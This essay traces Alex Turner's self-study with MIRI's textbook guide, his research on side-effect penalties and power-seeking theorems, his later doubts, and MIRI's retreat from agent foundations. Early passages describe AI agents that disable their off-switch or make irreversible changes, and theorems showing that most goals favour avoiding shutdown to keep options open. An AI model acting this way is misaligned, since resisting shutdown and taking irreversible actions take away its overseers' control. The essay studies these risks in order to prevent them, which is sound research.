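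His method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. He first tested it in tiny grid worlds, where an agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or disabling its off-switch. In 2020 he and his colleagues showed that it also worked in a larger and more chaotic environment. There, an AI rewarded for destroying red dots learned to leave fragile green patterns alone, although nothing penalized it specifically for touching them.

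Turner recalls writing the equation for the method on a library whiteboard after a conversation with a friend, and he does not connect it with any book. In *Turning Up the Heat* he says he had made "quite a bit of progress with impact measures" by picking up what he needed as he worked. His reason for studying textbooks was that people cannot notice the absence of a concept they have never met. For example, someone who had never studied information theory would not know when it offered a useful way to look at a problem. He also thought mathematical training made his thinking more rigorous.

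In 2019 he began trying to prove a claim known as instrumental convergence, which is that some strategies, such as staying alive, help with almost any goal. He used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. He defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

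Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and the average is over all possible draws. V(s) is the total reward that the best possible behavior would collect from s onward, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction at the front converts the total into a weighted average. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

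Turner and his co-authors proved that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to choose one of three other final states, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. There is then a three-in-four chance that the agent must stay on to get the highest reward. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021 and a sequel in 2022 that extended the result from optimal behavior to a much wider class of decision-makers.

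Turner's thesis contains 281 theorems. He later said that the power-seeking papers made effective use of the mathematics he had learned, but did not name a particular book. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, which he had added to the guide's list, is mainly about Markov decision processes, and Russell and Norvig also cover them.

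## How Turner, MIRI and other learners later judged the route

Turner had already begun to criticize how he had studied by the time NeurIPS accepted his power-seeking paper in 2021. He later questioned his reasons for studying, and then some of the research itself. He made these criticisms over nearly four years and they concern different things, so a regret about one need not apply to the others.

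### How Turner would have studied differently

In January 2021 Turner posted *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*. He had read Soares's posts on the subject, but thought he had missed lessons that might have doubled what he got from his books. He mainly regretted forgetting so much. He estimated that he had not durably remembered 95 percent of the content, even though he had done dozens of exercises and thought hard about why each definition took the form it did. When he returned to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it, he barely remembered the material that had been new to him.

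In early 2020 an interviewer asked Turner to compute an integral that required only integration by parts, a high school technique. He couldn't do it and failed the interview. At the time he was studying algebraic topology, functional analysis and representation theory. He had forgotten the technique once before, prior to opening the guide in 2018, and had brushed up on calculus the spring before the interview.

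Turner had long blamed his wrist injury for his fading interest in textbooks, but in late 2020 he decided that the real cause was forgetting. In his first months of study he had learned to write proofs and read notation quickly, and he kept those skills. By about the time he hurt his wrists, though, he had made most of the easy gains in them, and new books mostly offered facts that he soon forgot. The exception was real analysis, which he had added to the guide's list himself. He used it regularly in his research and remained fluent in it. The 95 percent figure is his own impression and covers definitions and theorems, not the skills he kept.

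His remedy was spaced repetition, reviewing flashcards at growing intervals. In college, he had used Anki, a common program for this, to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. He had never tried it for mathematics because he had once failed to memorize dozens of lines of pseudocode with it. He now recommended short cards that hide one part of a statement, along with examples small enough to work out mentally.

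The method takes little time because each card soon needs reviewing much less often. If every successful review makes the next wait 2.5 times as long, a card comes up six times in the first year, on about days 1, 4, 10, 25, 64 and 162, and only once in each of the next two years. Someone who added ten cards a day and never forgot one would have about 60 reviews a day after one year and 80 after three. Turner describes the daily workload as constant, which is nearly true.

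One reader of Turner's post had tried several times to make a habit of spaced repetition and failed each time, but endorsed the rest of its advice. Another comment reports reviewing on 362 days of the year, for an average of 19 minutes a day.

Turner also advised against finishing whole textbooks. In 2018 he had done nearly every exercise in some of his books, partly because he was afraid of missing a crucial concept and partly because a list of completed books looked good on a résumé. He now thought that crucial concepts recur so often that nobody misses them for long, and that 20 to 40 percent of a book's concepts and exercises give most of the benefit. He recommended reading several books at once, so that readers have time to absorb each idea before later chapters build on it.

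Turner also recommended easier books and rough explanations. In 2019 he had stopped at the second chapter of a high school chemistry textbook because he wanted to know why electrons can have only certain energies, and the answer requires quantum mechanics. Some of this advice was already in Soares's guide, which told readers to drop books they disliked and not to grind. Turner admitted he had known he should read easier books but had not.

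### His doubts about his motives and his research

In 2022, as he finished his PhD, Turner wrote about a different mistake. He had wanted to know as much as Yudkowsky and other prominent alignment researchers, and had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he owed a debt until he caught up. A list of prerequisites also gave him a clear next step, and he thought he would have felt adrift without one.

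Studying let Turner put off harder thinking. In the summer of 2019, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalization, because nobody ever feels ready for that exercise. He had preferred problems with clear boundaries, where he could enjoy proving new theorems, and he thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

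Turner regretted using study to postpone deciding what mattered, but in the same retrospective he counted learning a lot of mathematics among his achievements, along with his dissertation and the two NeurIPS papers.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he still admired his power-seeking papers as mathematics but thought they rested on a confusion about reward. In reinforcement learning, the training process uses reward to strengthen the behavior that led to it, but the trained system may not have reward as its goal. Turner's theorems describe what behavior would earn the most reward, so predicting what a trained system will do requires a further assumption. He wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first paper so that it would stop misleading people.

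Turner was less critical of his work on side effects. He wrote that it had not yet mattered for advanced AI because he had expected such systems to come from robotics and simulated games, but they had come from language models. He thought the method might still be useful for agents built on those models. Neither judgment counts against the textbooks, because their theorems remain true and a reader who had never read the guide could have made the same wrong assumption about reward or the same wrong forecast about AI.

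Turner moved to experimental work at the end of 2022, partly because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He later popularized steering vectors. To make one, a researcher runs a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of internal activations from the other. Adding the difference to the activations while the model runs changes the tone of its output. The technique uses some linear algebra, which was optional in the guide, but none of the logic that was central to the guide.

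### MIRI stops recommending its own guide

MIRI promised in 2014 to update the guide regularly, but notices it later added to Soares's text show that it gave up on that. In September 2016 it warned that the guide covered only its agent foundations agenda and not its newer machine learning agenda. In March 2019 it said that it had updated the guide only lightly since 2015. It now told programmers that they could apply for its AI risk workshops and engineering jobs without knowing anything about its research. It advised people interested in the theory to start with "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to use the guide's references only for the topics they wanted to pursue.

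The 2019 notice also quotes Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher whom people often asked what mathematics to study. He had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. He also advised them to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems", and he had written a set of exercises on them.

A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Fixed points come up in agent foundations because an agent that reasons about itself is part of what it reasons about. Suppose someone tells an agent that it will press a button with probability p, and in response the agent presses it with probability f(p). The forecast is correct only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, a correct forecast always exists, because f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. But if the agent presses the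 button whenever p is below one half and refuses otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the continuous case to more dimensions, and John Nash used theorems of this kind to prove that games have equilibria. A similar result in logic provides the self-referring sentences in the proof of Löb's theorem. Someone who follows Garrabrant's advice meets topology, game theory and logic through one idea, without reading a whole textbook on each.

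In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less and had stopped running the AI risk workshops. It referred readers to newer guides to independent research, and suggested contacting Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, or posting on LessWrong with further questions. Soares had described two routes to a job, and both depended on MIRI hiring.

When a LessWrong reader asked whether the list was still current, Garrabrant replied that MIRI had not really updated it since before he joined in 2015, and that he had read basically none of the books. He still defended the reasoning behind it, arguing that people who want to understand how minds work should learn mathematics, and that in a field without settled methods they should aim for breadth and foundations. But he advised anyone planning to study for two years and then ask MIRI for a job to talk to someone there first.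 He thought the mathematics made sense for people who would still want to understand minds if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty the next day.

His answer is good evidence that a MIRI researcher did not need these particular books, though he had clearly learned the mathematics somewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, who runs her own research program on the theory of learning agents, answered the same question with a different list. It covered computational complexity, probability, machine learning and bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Only one textbook on her list, *Understanding Machine Learning*, was also in the guide.

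### What other learners did with it

Some learners copied the order in which Soares and Turner studied, as well as their choice of books. *In set theory, everything is a set* gives two reasons for starting with Halmos: the belief that both men had begun with set theory, and the wish for an easy place to practice proofs. Soares had in fact read three other books first.

The post is about an exercise to show that any set E is a subset of the power set of the union of its members. For example, if E is {{1, 2}, {3}}, the union of its members is {1, 2, 3}. The power set of {1, 2, 3} is the set of all its subsets, including {1, 2} and {3}. The learner got stuck because they pictured E as a set of numbers, and it was not obvious how to take the union of numbers. They got past this when they remembered that Halmos builds numbers out of sets.

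One commenter compared building mathematics from set theory to programming in a deliberately awkward language, and preferred type theory. The same discussion included a defense of set theory as a common language that supplies tools such as Zorn's lemma, and an estimate that 99 percent of mathematics does not depend on the choice of foundation. On that view, Halmos is a reasonable place to learn to write proofs, but a learner who dislikes the book loses little by starting elsewhere.

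Another learner, who had a grant for six months of self-study, chose whatever sounded interesting from MIRI's guide and from a study guide that the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2021. Wentworth's guide is broader than Soares's, covering physics, economics and biology as well as mathematics and programming, and it prepares readers to work on unfamiliar problems rather than to read one organization's papers. The learner found the type theory book in MIRI's guide hard to read and mostly about something else, and recommended *Homotopy Type Theory*, which Soares had warned would lead people down a rabbit hole. The learner also found a collection of short articles more useful than any textbook for quickly understanding why alignment is difficult.

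Two people who entered the field with more support describe a different bottleneck. A physicist who visited the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on the theory of alignment, worked through its long reading list in 2023 but still could not explain what his project there had to do with AI safety. He would understand the connection after talking to the founder, Paul Christiano, then lose track of it once Christiano left the room. By the end of a ten-week visit in 2025, he could explain ARC's plan to outsiders, and he now works there full time.

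A former manager of MIRI's communications team began full-time technical work in January 2026 by studying with Wentworth. A few hours of his explanation gave her about a week of material to absorb, much of which he had never written down and no textbook could have supplied. In both cases, the learner already had a strong technical background.

MIRI's notices include no figures on how many people finished the guide or how many of its readers applied for jobs and got them. The first-person accounts cannot supply these figures, because people who gave up after a few chapters had little reason to write about it.

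### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI then gave up most of the research that the guide prepared people for. It announced in a newsletter that its top priority was now public communication and policy. Its leaders doubted that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and had more hope for international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development. The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough.

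That judgment was about time, and MIRI praised the team's work in the same announcement. A commenter asked why an organization that wanted a long pause in AI development would not fund research to be done during it. A MIRI staff member replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed. An employee later commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal that the team had been a "slam dunk" for its day and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

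The researchers had to find their own funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Even an established agent foundations researcher could not count on a salaried post, so a self-taught newcomer's prospects look worse than they did in 2014.

By December 2025, MIRI had one team for communications and one for governance, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house (MIRI, 2025). Its 2026 fellowship resembles the old workshops in that one of its main goals is to find full-time staff, but its subject is governance. Fellows spend a week choosing a project and seven weeks working on it under the governance team's guidance, according to *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025).

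Other organizations now offer places to people interested in theory. The physicist at ARC wrote in 2026 that such people had few options when he visited the year before but now have many, and he urged academics to apply. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory group, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. It aims to develop alignment methods that justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. But much of this work concerns how neural networks learn rather than the idealized agents of MIRI's papers. Kosoy's list, which includes probability and learning theory, is closer to it than the guide's chapters on provability logic.

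### What to learn when AI can write proofs

AI can now do much of the proving. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a major theorem of geometry. The theorem is that a shape defined by polynomial equations can be replaced by a smooth one that matches it everywhere except at its sharp points and crossings. The curve y² = x³, for example, has a sharp point at the origin. Substituting t = y/x turns the equation into x = t², a smooth parabola. Resolution wanted the theorem because the sets of neural network settings that fit the data equally well have sharp points like this, and their geometry affects how well a network handles new cases.

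A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan that followed the existing literature, then handed it over to them. In about a week, the agents produced some 600,000 lines of checked proof at an estimated cost of $135,000. The mathematics was already known, but formalizing it gave Resolution a library it has since used to extend the theory.

One writer on alignment concluded in a 2026 note, which they described as little more than shower thoughts, that better mathematical AI should help alignment more than capabilities, as long as people actually use it for alignment. They reasoned that making AI more capable depends mostly on computing power, data and trial and error, and needs fairly basic mathematics, while agent foundations depends heavily on proving new things about agents in very general settings.

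The writer also objected that AI systems have proved famous conjectures within well-developed fields, whereas much of the mathematics of AI safety has no agreed formulation yet. The writer thought existing tools such as logic, model theory and Bayesian inference were probably enough to express the problems, and that the hard part was finding simple models that capture what matters. A critic of agent foundations had the more basic complaint that the field had never connected its idealized models to real systems, and if that is right, faster proofs will not help much.

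For someone deciding what to study, the argument puts less emphasis on producing proofs and more on understanding them and choosing what to prove. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what would have taken them hours. They still have to come up with ideas for theorems, reorganize the results and understand them. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to their subject, rather than ask as spectators what will happen to it.

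Much of what Turner forgot was definitions and theorems, which an AI system can now supply on request. The proof-writing skill he kept is also less scarce than it was in 2018. But even if an AI had proved all 281 of his theorems for him, he could still have made the same mistaken assumption about reward, and he needed to understand the definitions to see what was wrong with it.
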